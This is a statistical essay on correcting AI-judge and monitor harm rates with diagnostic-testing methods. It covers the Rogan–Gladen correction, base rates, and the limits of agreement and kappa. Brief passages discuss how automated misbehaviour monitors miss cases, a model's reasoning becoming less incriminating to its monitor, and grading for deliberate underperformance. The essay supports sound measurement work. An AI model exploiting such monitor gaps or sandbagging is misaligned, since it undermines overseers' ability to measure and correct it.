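# Correcting failure and harm rates reported by AI judges with methods from diagnostic testing

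## AI judges as imperfect diagnostic tests

An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's output and gives a verdict. In the simplest setup, a developer writes a prompt containing the user's request, the model's response and a short rubric, and the judge answers yes (harmful, or failed) or no. The developer runs the judge over thousands of outputs and reports the fraction of yes verdicts in a paper or release document as the model's harm or failure rate.

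AI judges make mistakes, so the failure or harm rate they report can be well above or below the real one. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with screening tests. A test misses some sick people and raises a false alarm for some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive does not show how common the disease is. Epidemiologists developed corrections that use the test's error rates. These apply to AI judges with little change, because a judge that answers yes or no is a diagnostic test, with outputs in the place of patients.

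### Why developers let judges count

Developers use AI judges mainly because people can't read enough outputs. Serious failures of current models are so rare that a person would have to read a great many outputs to find a handful, and developers want a new count for every model. Some also want counts during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks automated flags for misbehaviour across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI also warns in the post that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take prolonged observation to detect.

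OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports such a count. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new last turn. An automated monitor then rated each new turn's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

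OpenAI writes that the monitor's level 4, for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, has "only ever been triggered as a false positive" or in synthetic tests of the monitor. For level 3, OpenAI gives four examples, but neither the share of flags that people confirmed nor an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed. Both matter at rates this low. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless task in 2,000 would produce about 27 flags on 54,218 harmless tasks, which is most of Astra's 34. There can be at most 34 false alarms, but the flag count doesn't limit how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI also reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought, which this monitor reads, is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

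### The four counts behind a reported rate

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs, 130 of them harmful, and a judge that catches 80% of the harmful ones and passes 97% of the harmless ones. Every quantity used to describe a diagnostic test can be calculated from one table of counts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 104 | 296 | 400 |
| Judge passes | 26 | 9,574 | 9,600 |
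| All | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

The columns are based on the reference label, which the developer treats as correct and which usually comes from a human expert. The true rate, θ, is the share of outputs that are harmful according to that label, here 130 in 10,000, or 1.3%. The apparent rate, p, is the share that the judge flags, here 400 in 10,000, or 4%. A developer who publishes the judge's count therefore reports about three times the true rate.

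Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a harmful output, here 104/130 = 0.80. Machine-learning papers call it recall. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that the judge passes a harmless output, here 9,574/9,870 = 0.97. The positive class here is harmful or failed outputs. Some papers on AI judges use correct answers as the positive class instead, which swaps the two values.

Predictive values condition on the judge's verdict rather than on the truth. The positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision, is the probability that an output the judge flagged is harmful, here 104/400, or 26%. The negative predictive value is the probability that an output the judge passed is harmless, here 9,574/9,600, or 99.7%.

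It may seem odd that a judge with such respectable error rates is wrong in three flags out of four. The harmless outputs outnumber the harmful ones by about 76 to 1, so 3% of the harmless pile is a bigger number than 80% of the harmful pile. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation:

p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ)

The first term, 1.04% in the example, is the harm that the judge catches, and the second, 2.96%, is false alarms. If the model did no harm, the judge would still report a harm rate of 3%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) calls the apparent rate a biased estimate of prevalence, epidemiology's word for the true rate, because it counts false positives as well as true ones.

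Youden's J combines sensitivity and specificity in one figure, Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.77 here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses, flagging harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes it as a standard summary of test quality. When the true rate changes by one percentage point, the apparent rate changes by J points. If the developer halves the number of harmful outputs from 130 to 65, the judge's flags fall only from 400 to 350, or from 4% to 3.5% of outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, the standard way to recover θ from p, divides by J, so its estimate is unreliable when J is close to 0.

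All of this assumes that the reference labels are correct, but in practice they can be unreliable. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example from tests of how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The monitor's scores fell on two groups of tests, so OpenAI staff read through its apparent errors. In many of the "false positives", the monitor had flagged behaviour as broadly suspicious, while the separate grader that supplied the reference labels was looking for one specific failure. OpenAI concluded that this mismatch might explain much of the fall, and decided to drop both groups from future system cards until it had repaired them. Sensitivity and specificity always describe a judge relative to some reference, and if the two answer slightly different questions, they will disagree even when each answers its own question correctly.

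The same card borrows the term "prevalence" from epidemiology. OpenAI reports an "extrapolated prevalence" from automatically labelled conversations, and estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. It advises caution because of drift in user traffic and in its own pipelines, and because production contexts are difficult to reconstruct. It does not list the labeller's error rate as a reason for caution, although a labeller that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless outputs would report a violation rate above the 0.0466% implied by the estimate even if no output violated the policy.

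### What moves with the base rate

Sensitivity depends only on the harmful column of the table, and specificity only on the harmless column, so adding more harmless outputs of the same kind changes neither. Predictive values use both columns, so they depend on how many outputs are in each. The table below holds the judge's sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.97, and changes only the number of harmful outputs among the 10,000.

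| Harmful outputs | Flags | Apparent rate | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (1.3%) | 400 | 4.0% | 26% | 99.7% |
| 1,300 (13%) | 1,301 | 13.0% | 80% | 97.0% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,150 | 41.5% | 96% | 82.9% |

The judge overcounts harm when it is rare and undercounts it when it is common. When about 13% of outputs are harmful, its false alarms and misses happen to cancel. A developer who tested it on a set with 13% harmful outputs would find the reported rate almost exactly right, but the rate it reports on ordinary traffic could be badly wrong.

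*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, uses a real judge with figures close to these. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, so "similar" is the positive class. On 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (specificity 0.968). Of its 64 "similar" verdicts, 61 were right, a precision of 95%. But 43% of the 164 pairs were similar. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of 1.3%, the precision would be 26%, so the 95% figure greatly overstates how reliable a "similar" verdict would be where similar pairs are rare.

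The assumption that Se and Sp stay constant concerns the outputs as well as the judge. It holds when both harmful and harmless outputs are as easy to recognise in the new data as in the old. The study of AI reviewers lists this as a limitation, because it applied Se and Sp from 164 pairs to 65,704 pairs.

Humans often check only the outputs a judge flagged, which make up one row of the table. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher followed up by hand on those it scored as concerning. This kind of follow-up can identify false alarms and show the positive predictive value on that batch. It cannot find harmful outputs that the judge passed, like the 26 in the example, so sensitivity remains unknown.

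### How far judges' error rates vary

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human annotators on the same model outputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful content, and nearly always use an automated judge to count the successes. Gao took 596 completions from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and treated the majority label from each completion's three human annotators as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained specifically for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short rubric that asked for a yes or a no.

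Gao published precision, recall and accuracy. Those figures and the counts of true positives imply that about 270 of the 596 completions (45%) were harmful. The other columns below follow by arithmetic.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Precision | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.835 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.810 | 36% |
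| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.940 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.889 | 3% |

The same completions would give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. In Gao's summary, the classifier flags too much, while the chat models have high precision but miss a lot. That fits the two Qwen models, but Phi-3.5-mini has lower precision than the classifier and still undercounts. A judge undercounts if its misses outnumber its false alarms and overcounts if they are fewer. Phi-3.5-mini misses about 95 harmful completions and wrongly flags about 41, while the classifier misses about 7 and wrongly flags about 52. Precision does not measure misses, and Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges while missing five in six harmful completions.

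These numbers are probably not typical of the judges that large developers use. The chat models are small, Gao did not tune their prompts and says the wording may explain part of the low recall, and the classifier had the advantage of its own benchmark's validation set. GPT-5.4's figures in the study of reviewers are far better, though on a different task. But low recall also occurs outside benchmarks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that checks transaction agents in production, with a recall of roughly 0.2 when measured over patterns of failure. That judge flagged nothing in the study's main batch, and the paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate, which seems right for a judge that misses so much. The paper also concludes that any nonzero rate from such a judge is an undercount, but this is true only when there are fewer false alarms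 than misses. In the running example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 and the same specificity of 0.97 would flag 322 outputs and report 3.2%, well above the true 1.3%.

The same thing happens if we apply Gao's judges to the running example's 10,000 outputs and assume that their error rates stay the same. The HarmBench classifier, which has by far the highest J of the four, would report a rate of 17% when the true rate is 1.3%. Qwen2.5-7B would report 1.1%, which is close to the true rate, but about 90 of its 113 flags would be false and it would miss 107 of the 130 harmful outputs. The assumption is doubtful for the HarmBench classifier, whose specificity on everyday outputs is probably higher than 0.84. Every harmless completion in Gao's data answers a harmful request, and most everyday outputs look much less like harm than that. To find out how much higher the specificity is, a developer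 would need to have people label a sample of everyday outputs.

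## The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the share of outputs that the judge flags to the share that are harmful. The relation between the two rates given earlier follows from the law of total probability, because every flag falls on either a harmful or a harmless output:

p = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

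p = θ · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the running example this is (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 1.3%, which is the true rate. In counts, the judge would raise 300 false alarms if all 10,000 outputs were harmless. Replacing a harmless output with a harmful one adds J, or 0.77, flags on average. The judge raised 400 flags, 100 more than it would with no harmful outputs, so there are 100 / 0.77, or about 130, harmful outputs. The correction recovers only this total and doesn't identify which 104 of the 400 flags are right.

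The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Levy and Kass discussed it earlier, in a 1970 work cited in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023). Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed the same formula for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026).

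### Which way the raw rate errs

*Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys, writes the raw rate's net error, false alarms minus misses, as

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se)

The error is zero when θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which we can call the judge's break-even rate. The raw rate is too high when θ is below the break-even rate and too low when θ is above it. In the running example, the break-even rate is 0.03 / 0.23, or about 13%, which is where the judge's errors cancelled in the earlier table.

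An imperfect judge therefore pulls every model's reported failure rate towards the same number. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. They treat "correct" as the positive class, but if failure is the positive class, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.90 and a break-even failure rate of 25%. It would report a failure rate of 16% for a model that fails 10% of the time and 34% for one that fails 40% of the time, so a 30-point gap would shrink to 18 points.

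Among Gao's judges, the HarmBench classifier's false positives and false negatives would cancel out if about 86% of the completions were harmful, and Phi-3.5-mini's would if just over a quarter were. Since 45% were harmful, the HarmBench classifier overcounted harmful completions and Phi-3.5-mini undercounted them.

The raw rate is accurate enough only when the true rate is near the break-even rate. By the review's method, the raw rate from the judge in the running example is within two percentage points of the true rate only when the true rate is between 4.3% and 21.7%. The Bristol Vaccine Centre's software documentation instead gives the specificity a test needs for its false positives and false negatives to cancel, which is 0.978 for a sensitivity of 0.8 and a true rate of 10%. At the running example's true rate of 1.3%, the judge would need a specificity of about 0.997.

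### Judges that can barely tell harmful from harmless

The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any error in p by 1/J. In the running example, an error of one point in the raw rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate. Qwen2.5-3B, the weakest of Gao's judges, has a J of about 0.05, so the same error would become 20 points. When J is 0, the flags contain no information about the true rate and the formula divides by zero.

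According to Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure is only a "test" if it detects disease better than chance, which means that J must be above 0. Edwards and colleagues add that the formula still works when J is negative. Suppose a developer garbles the prompt, and the judge flags 10% of harmful outputs and 80% of harmless ones. J is −0.7, and the correction still recovers the true rate, because consistently reversed answers are as informative as consistently correct ones. The correction is risky when J is near 0, because a small error in the estimates of Se and Sp could even change J's sign.

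*Catching One in Five* applies the correction to a judge with very low sensitivity. If such a judge flags 10% of outputs, the paper calculates that between 29% and 56% of all outputs are true failures. The higher figure assumes a sensitivity of 0.18 and no false alarms, and the lower assumes a sensitivity of 0.22 and a specificity of 0.95. The paper assumed these specificities rather than measuring them. At a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 0, because false alarms alone could account for every flag.

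When the judge flags nothing, as in the study's main batch, the numerator of the correction is Sp − 1, so the estimate can't be above zero. A reader who knows the judge's sensitivity can sometimes still bound the true rate. For example, a judge that caught each failure independently with probability 0.2 would flag nothing in a batch with 20 failures only about 1% of the time. But the paper measured recall over patterns of failure, and the correction needs sensitivity over individual outputs. A judge that misses every instance of a pattern can flag nothing in a batch with hundreds of failures.

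### Estimates below zero

If J is positive, the corrected rate is negative when p is below 1 − Sp, and it is above 1 when p is above Se (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). Neither could happen if the developer had the exact values of p, Se and Sp for the same set of outputs. In practice, the developer estimates Se and Sp from a validation sample, and the estimates can be wrong.

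An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much the corrected rate can depend on a few labels. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. The corrected rate is 2.4%. It would have been 5.7% if all 32 people without HIV had tested negative, and about −1% if only 30 had.

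The same thing can happen to the judge in the running example, even with a larger validation sample. Suppose the sample includes 200 outputs that people labeled harmless. If the judge's true specificity is 0.97, it will wrongly flag six of them on average, but nine or more in about 15% of such samples. With nine or more false flags, the estimated specificity is 0.955 or lower, so a raw rate of 4% gives a negative corrected rate.

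Flor and colleagues simulated about a million data sets and found that 4% of the corrected rates were below 0% or above 100%. They warn that this figure depends on their choice of scenarios, in which true rates were drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. For rare harms, the share below zero would probably be much higher. They also cite an Australian survey of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only raw rates. Correcting those rates would have given negative values for two age groups.

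Ravikumar (2026) faced this problem with an AI judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* He asked four language models to recommend items from three catalogues, and counted a recommendation as a hallucination if the item was not in the catalogue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw eight candidate entries for each recommendation and decided which, if any, was the same item. Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand, estimated the judge's accuracy separately for each catalogue, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction.

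On MovieLens, a catalogue of films, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. When J is positive, this happens only if p is below 1 − Sp, the judge's false-alarm rate. Ravikumar's published figures imply that this rate was estimated from 40 labels, all for films in the catalogue. The judge wrongly called one of the 40 a hallucination, so the estimated rate is 2.5%. Ravikumar's explanation is that the judge's specificity rests on only three labels. But his positive class is "in the catalogue", so his specificity is the judge's sensitivity to hallucinations, which doesn't affect the sign of the corrected rate. The judge caught all three hallucinations, so its estimated sensitivity is 1. Using these two estimates in the correction gives the rates in the table.

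| Model | Raw rate on MovieLens | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | −1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | −1.3% |

If the judge had classified that one film correctly, the correction would have left all four raw rates unchanged. Several hundred more labels for real films might have helped, but more labels for hallucinated films would not have. Forty real films are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2.5% from a much lower one. A judge that wrongly flags one real film in 200 would still flag at least one of 40 about 18% of the time.

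On Amazon's toy catalogue, where hallucinations are common, the correction behaved much better. It widened the four models' range of rates from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%. The judge's errors on the toy labels imply a break-even rate of about 55%, so the correction lowered the three rates that were already below 55% and raised the fourth. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as his main result for all three catalogues, which seems reasonable given how few labels he had.

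OpenAI's monitor flagged only 0.063% of Astra's turns, so its counts would be even harder to correct. Suppose OpenAI labelled 1,000 harmless turns to measure the monitor's specificity. If the monitor flagged one of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 0.1% and Astra's corrected rate would be negative. If it flagged none, the correction would subtract nothing, and all 34 flags would count as real.

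A negative estimate is still somewhat informative. Edwards and colleagues point out that a given raw rate rules out some combinations of Se and Sp. For example, if the monitor does better than chance, Astra's flag rate implies that the monitor's specificity on those turns was at least about 99.94%. If a validation sample suggests a much lower specificity, either the sample is too small or its outputs differ from the ones being counted. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may then be better not to correct the rate until the cause is clear.

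### Truncation and the bias of a ratio

People usually truncate the estimate, replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the raw share is below 3.2%, the error rate on dissimilar pairs (3 of 94).

Truncation never makes a single estimate worse, since the true rate can't be negative. But it does make estimates too high on average, because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves the ones that are too high unchanged. In the running example, suppose the sensitivity is known to be 0.80 and the validation sample is equally likely to give a specificity of 0.95 or 0.99, when the true value is 0.97. The first gives a corrected rate of −1.3% and the second gives 3.8%. These average 1.23%, close to the true 1.3%, but truncating the first to zero raises the average to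 1.9%.

*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found the same effect in simulations. The corrected rate was generally unbiased, but it was too high when the true rate was at most 5% and the specificity at most 0.95. Without truncation, the bias was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario, so truncation caused most of the bias. The bias adds up if a developer corrects and truncates the rates for twenty harm categories separately and then sums them. Readers may also take a corrected harm rate of 0.0% to mean that the developer found no harm, when the estimate may have been negative because the validation sample was small. It would be better to publish the untruncated figure as well.

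The small gap between 1.23% and 1.3% in the example has a different cause. The correction is a ratio, and the average of a ratio of uncertain numbers is generally not the ratio of their averages. Even without truncation, then, plugging in estimates of Se and Sp introduces some bias, which is approximately

[θ · Var(Se) − (1 − θ) · Var(Sp)] / J²

where Var(Se) and Var(Sp) are the variances of the two estimates. When harm is rare, the second term usually dominates and the corrected rate is slightly too low on average. With 100 labelled harmless outputs in the running example, this bias is about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the raw rate.

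Lee and colleagues worked out how many validation labels are needed to make this bias smaller than the raw rate's. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both q and the labels are split evenly between the two classes, it takes roughly 2q / (2q − 1)² labels, or about 3 for q = 0.9, 30 for q = 0.6 and 110 for q = 0.55. These numbers are small because they only concern the average error. Any one corrected rate can still be far from the truth, as the −1.3% and 3.8% above show.

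### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

Correcting the raw rate removes most of its bias but adds random error. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, takes both into account: it is the square of the bias plus the variance. The raw rate's mean squared error is

(p − θ)² + p(1 − p) / n

where n is the number of outputs the judge read. Edwards and colleagues reproduce Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected rate. If the validation sample has m harmful and r harmless outputs, the variance is

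[p(1 − p)/n + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²

If we ignore the small bias of the ratio, the corrected rate is worse than the raw rate when its variance is larger than the raw rate's mean squared error.

If the developer in the running example knew Se and Sp exactly, the corrected rate would be more accurate than the raw rate for any n above 36. When Se and Sp are estimated, the number of labelled harmless outputs matters most. Suppose the developer has 10,000 judge verdicts and 50 labelled harmful outputs. With fewer than about 66 labelled harmless outputs, the corrected rate has a larger mean squared error than the raw rate. At 66, both are typically off by about 2.7 points, which is too inaccurate to be of much use when the true rate is 1.3%. With 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the corrected rate's standard error falls to about 0.7 points, while the raw rate remains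 2.7 points too high however many outputs the judge reads.

In the HIV survey, the correction does not seem to have improved the estimate. The corrected rate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the true rate is 2.4%, the raw rate is 2.9 points too high and has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a typical error of about 3.3 points. By this measure the raw rate is slightly more accurate, although the comparison depends on the 2.4% figure, which is very uncertain.

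The raw rate is also more accurate when the true rate is near the judge's break-even rate. If 13% of the outputs in the running example were harmful, the raw rate would have no bias, and the corrected rate's variance would be at least 1.7 times the raw rate's, however many labels the developer collected. But the developer can't know in advance that the true rate is near 13%, and a raw rate of 13% is evidence for it only if the estimates of Se and Sp are good.

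## Why agreement and kappa do not show whether a rate is right

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but developers who check a judge against human labels often publish only one figure, usually raw agreement or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. Ravikumar describes choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels as usual practice. A judge can score well on both measures and still produce a badly wrong rate.

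Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. With FP false alarms and FN misses among N outputs, it is

agreement = 1 − (FP + FN) / N

The judge in the running example agrees with the reference on 9,678 of 10,000 outputs, or 96.8%. A judge that passed every output would agree on 98.7%, because only 130 of the outputs are harmful.

Kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

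κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = θ · p + (1 − θ) · (1 − p)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect if the judge raised the same number of flags but placed them at random. In the running example Pe is 94.8%, so kappa is 0.38. Kappa would be 0 for a judge that passed everything and 1 for a perfect judge.

The error in the raw rate, as the break-even calculation showed, is false alarms minus misses, or in counts

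p − θ = (FP − FN) / N

A judge's net bias is the share of cases it wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly leaves unflagged, while agreement depends on the sum of those two shares. Agreement does limit the bias. If a judge agrees with the reference 95% of the time, its reported rate can be off by at most five percentage points in either direction, but that margin is too wide for a developer measuring a rate of 1%. Kappa doesn't reveal the bias either, because it combines the same agreement with the judge's flag rate in a way that can hide the difference between the two kinds of error.

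### Two judges on the same outputs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, and tries out two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| False alarms | 30 of 900 | 50 of 900 |
| Agreement | 94% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Reported failure rate | 10% | 15% |

Judge B has the higher agreement and the higher kappa, but it reports a rate 50% higher than the true one. Judge A makes 60 errors but reports exactly the true rate, because its 30 misses cancel its 30 false alarms. Landis and Koch's scale, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces, gives both judges the same label, because any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

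However, A's rate is accurate only by luck. A has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.967, so its break-even rate is 10%, and the developer tested it on outputs with a 10% failure rate. In the next table, both judges' sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and only the true rate changes.

| True rate | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | A | 96.1% | 0.40 | 4.7% |
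| 2% | B | 94.6% | 0.40 | 7.4% |
| 10% | A | 94.0% | 0.67 | 10.0% |
| 10% | B | 95.0% | 0.77 | 15.0% |
| 50% | A | 83.3% | 0.67 | 36.7% |
| 50% | B | 97.2% | 0.94 | 52.8% |

If the developer improved the model until it failed only 2% of the time, A would report 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. A would now have the higher agreement, and the two kappas would be almost equal. At a true rate of 50%, B would report the more accurate rate. So which judge has the higher agreement, and which reports the more accurate raw rate, depends on the model's true failure rate, even though neither judge changes.

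J doesn't depend on the true rate. It is 0.67 for A and 0.94 for B, and B gives the more precise corrected rate. Suppose the developer uses the 1,000 labelled outputs as a validation sample and then runs each judge over 10,000 new ones. If the true rate is 10%, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with A and 0.8 with B. At a true rate of 2% the gap is smaller, with standard errors of 0.94 points for A and 0.84 for B, because B's extra false alarms matter more and its perfect sensitivity matters less.

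### Why kappa moves with the failure rate

With some algebra, kappa can be written in terms of J:

κ = 2θ(1 − θ) · J / [θ(1 − p) + p(1 − θ)]

Kappa equals J when the judge flags exactly as many outputs as are really harmful, and also when half of the outputs are harmful. When harm is very rare, kappa's numerator approaches zero but its denominator doesn't, because false alarms keep p above 0. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.77 when 13% of outputs are harmful and 0.38 when 1.3% are.

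Feinstein and Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa in 1990, which Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate with small tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. One is that kappa can be low despite high agreement if nearly all cases fall into one category. Two raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases can have a kappa of 0.70 when the categories are about equally common, but 0.32 when both raters put at least 85 of the cases in the same category.

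*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding, and they agreed on 53. Kappa was only 0.18, because they agreed on "yes" for 52 dogs and "no" for just one. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

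The other paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher for two raters who disagree about how common the condition is than for two who agree on it. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, both raters call 60 of 100 cases positive. They give the same label to 60 cases, and kappa is 0.17. In another table the raters also give the same label to 60 cases, but one calls 60 positive and the other only 30, and kappa is 0.26. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that this can happen.

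When fewer than half of the outputs are failures, Pe falls as the judge's flag rate rises. Among judges with equal agreement on the same reference labels, the one that reports the highest failure rate therefore has the highest kappa. Suppose three judges each make 60 errors on the developer's 1,000 outputs. The first makes only misses, so it reports a failure rate of 4%, and its kappa is 0.55. The second makes 30 misses and 30 false alarms, so it reports 10%, and its kappa is 0.67. The third makes only false alarms, so it reports 16%, and its kappa is 0.74.

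Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested in 1993 that anyone who reports kappa should also report two further numbers. Their prevalence index is the difference between the two kinds of agreement, (TP − TN) / N, where TP counts the failures that the judge flags and TN the harmless outputs that it passes. Their bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, and if one of the raters is the reference, this is the judge's net bias. Writing PI and BI for the two indices,

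κ = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A large prevalence index lowers kappa and a large bias index raises it, which explains both paradoxes. Kappa depends on the square of the bias index, so it can't show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report these extra indices.

Statisticians have also proposed replacements for kappa that vary less with prevalence. These include 2Po − 1 (known as PABAK), Gwet's AC1 and Bangdiwala's statistic, the one Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 compares agreement with a conceptually different baseline from kappa's. These replacements would not help the developer here, because all three still rank judge B above judge A despite B's inflated rate. PABAK is 0.88 for A and 0.90 for B, and the other two are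 both 0.93 for A and 0.94 for B.

### Choosing a judge by net bias or by J

Ravikumar chose his judge by net bias. He rejected F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because a rule that called every recommended title genuine had a higher F1 than one of the real matching methods he tested. On his labelled items, the judge he chose made 16 false alarms and 8 misses, so it overstated the hallucination rate by 4 points.

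Net bias is the right criterion when the raw rate will be published and new outputs fail about as often as the labelled ones. It is the wrong criterion when the failure rate changes, as it did for judge A. If Se and Sp stay constant, net bias falls in a straight line from 1 − Sp when no outputs are harmful to −(1 − Se) when all are. A judge with a small net bias at two very different true rates therefore has a small one at every rate in between. Ravikumar's stricter version of his criterion, the worst net bias in any of his three catalogues, partly tests for this, because by his labels 7% of the items in one catalogue were hallucinations and 53% in another.

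Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J instead. They say that a developer comparing models by how often they misbehave needs a measure of judges that does not depend on how many failures the labelled set contains, stays the same if the class names are swapped, and counts errors on both classes. Accuracy (their term for raw agreement), F1 and kappa all fail the first requirement, and F1 also ignores the harmless outputs that the judge passed. They add that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. J meets all three requirements, and the difference the judge reports between two models' failure rates is the true difference multiplied by J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, (Se + Sp) / 2, which ranks judges in the same order on a more familiar scale.

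Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models by violation rate. In 75% of the choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation did not include kappa, so the case against kappa rests on the argument alone. The researchers drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random from 0 to 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, whereas developers mostly choose among better ones.

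J is a good first criterion, but it leaves out random error, and a judge with a higher J may also have a noisier flag count. If Se and Sp are known, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula reduces to a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n) / J

and the same ratio governs how easily the judge can tell two models apart. One of Collot and colleagues' own examples shows that it matters. On 1,000 outputs with 200 failures, one judge catches 50 failures and raises 20 false alarms, and the other catches 40 and raises none. Their J values are 0.225 and 0.20, and the paper says that the first judge is better. But with 1,000 outputs to count, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 3.6 points with the first judge and 3.1 with the second.

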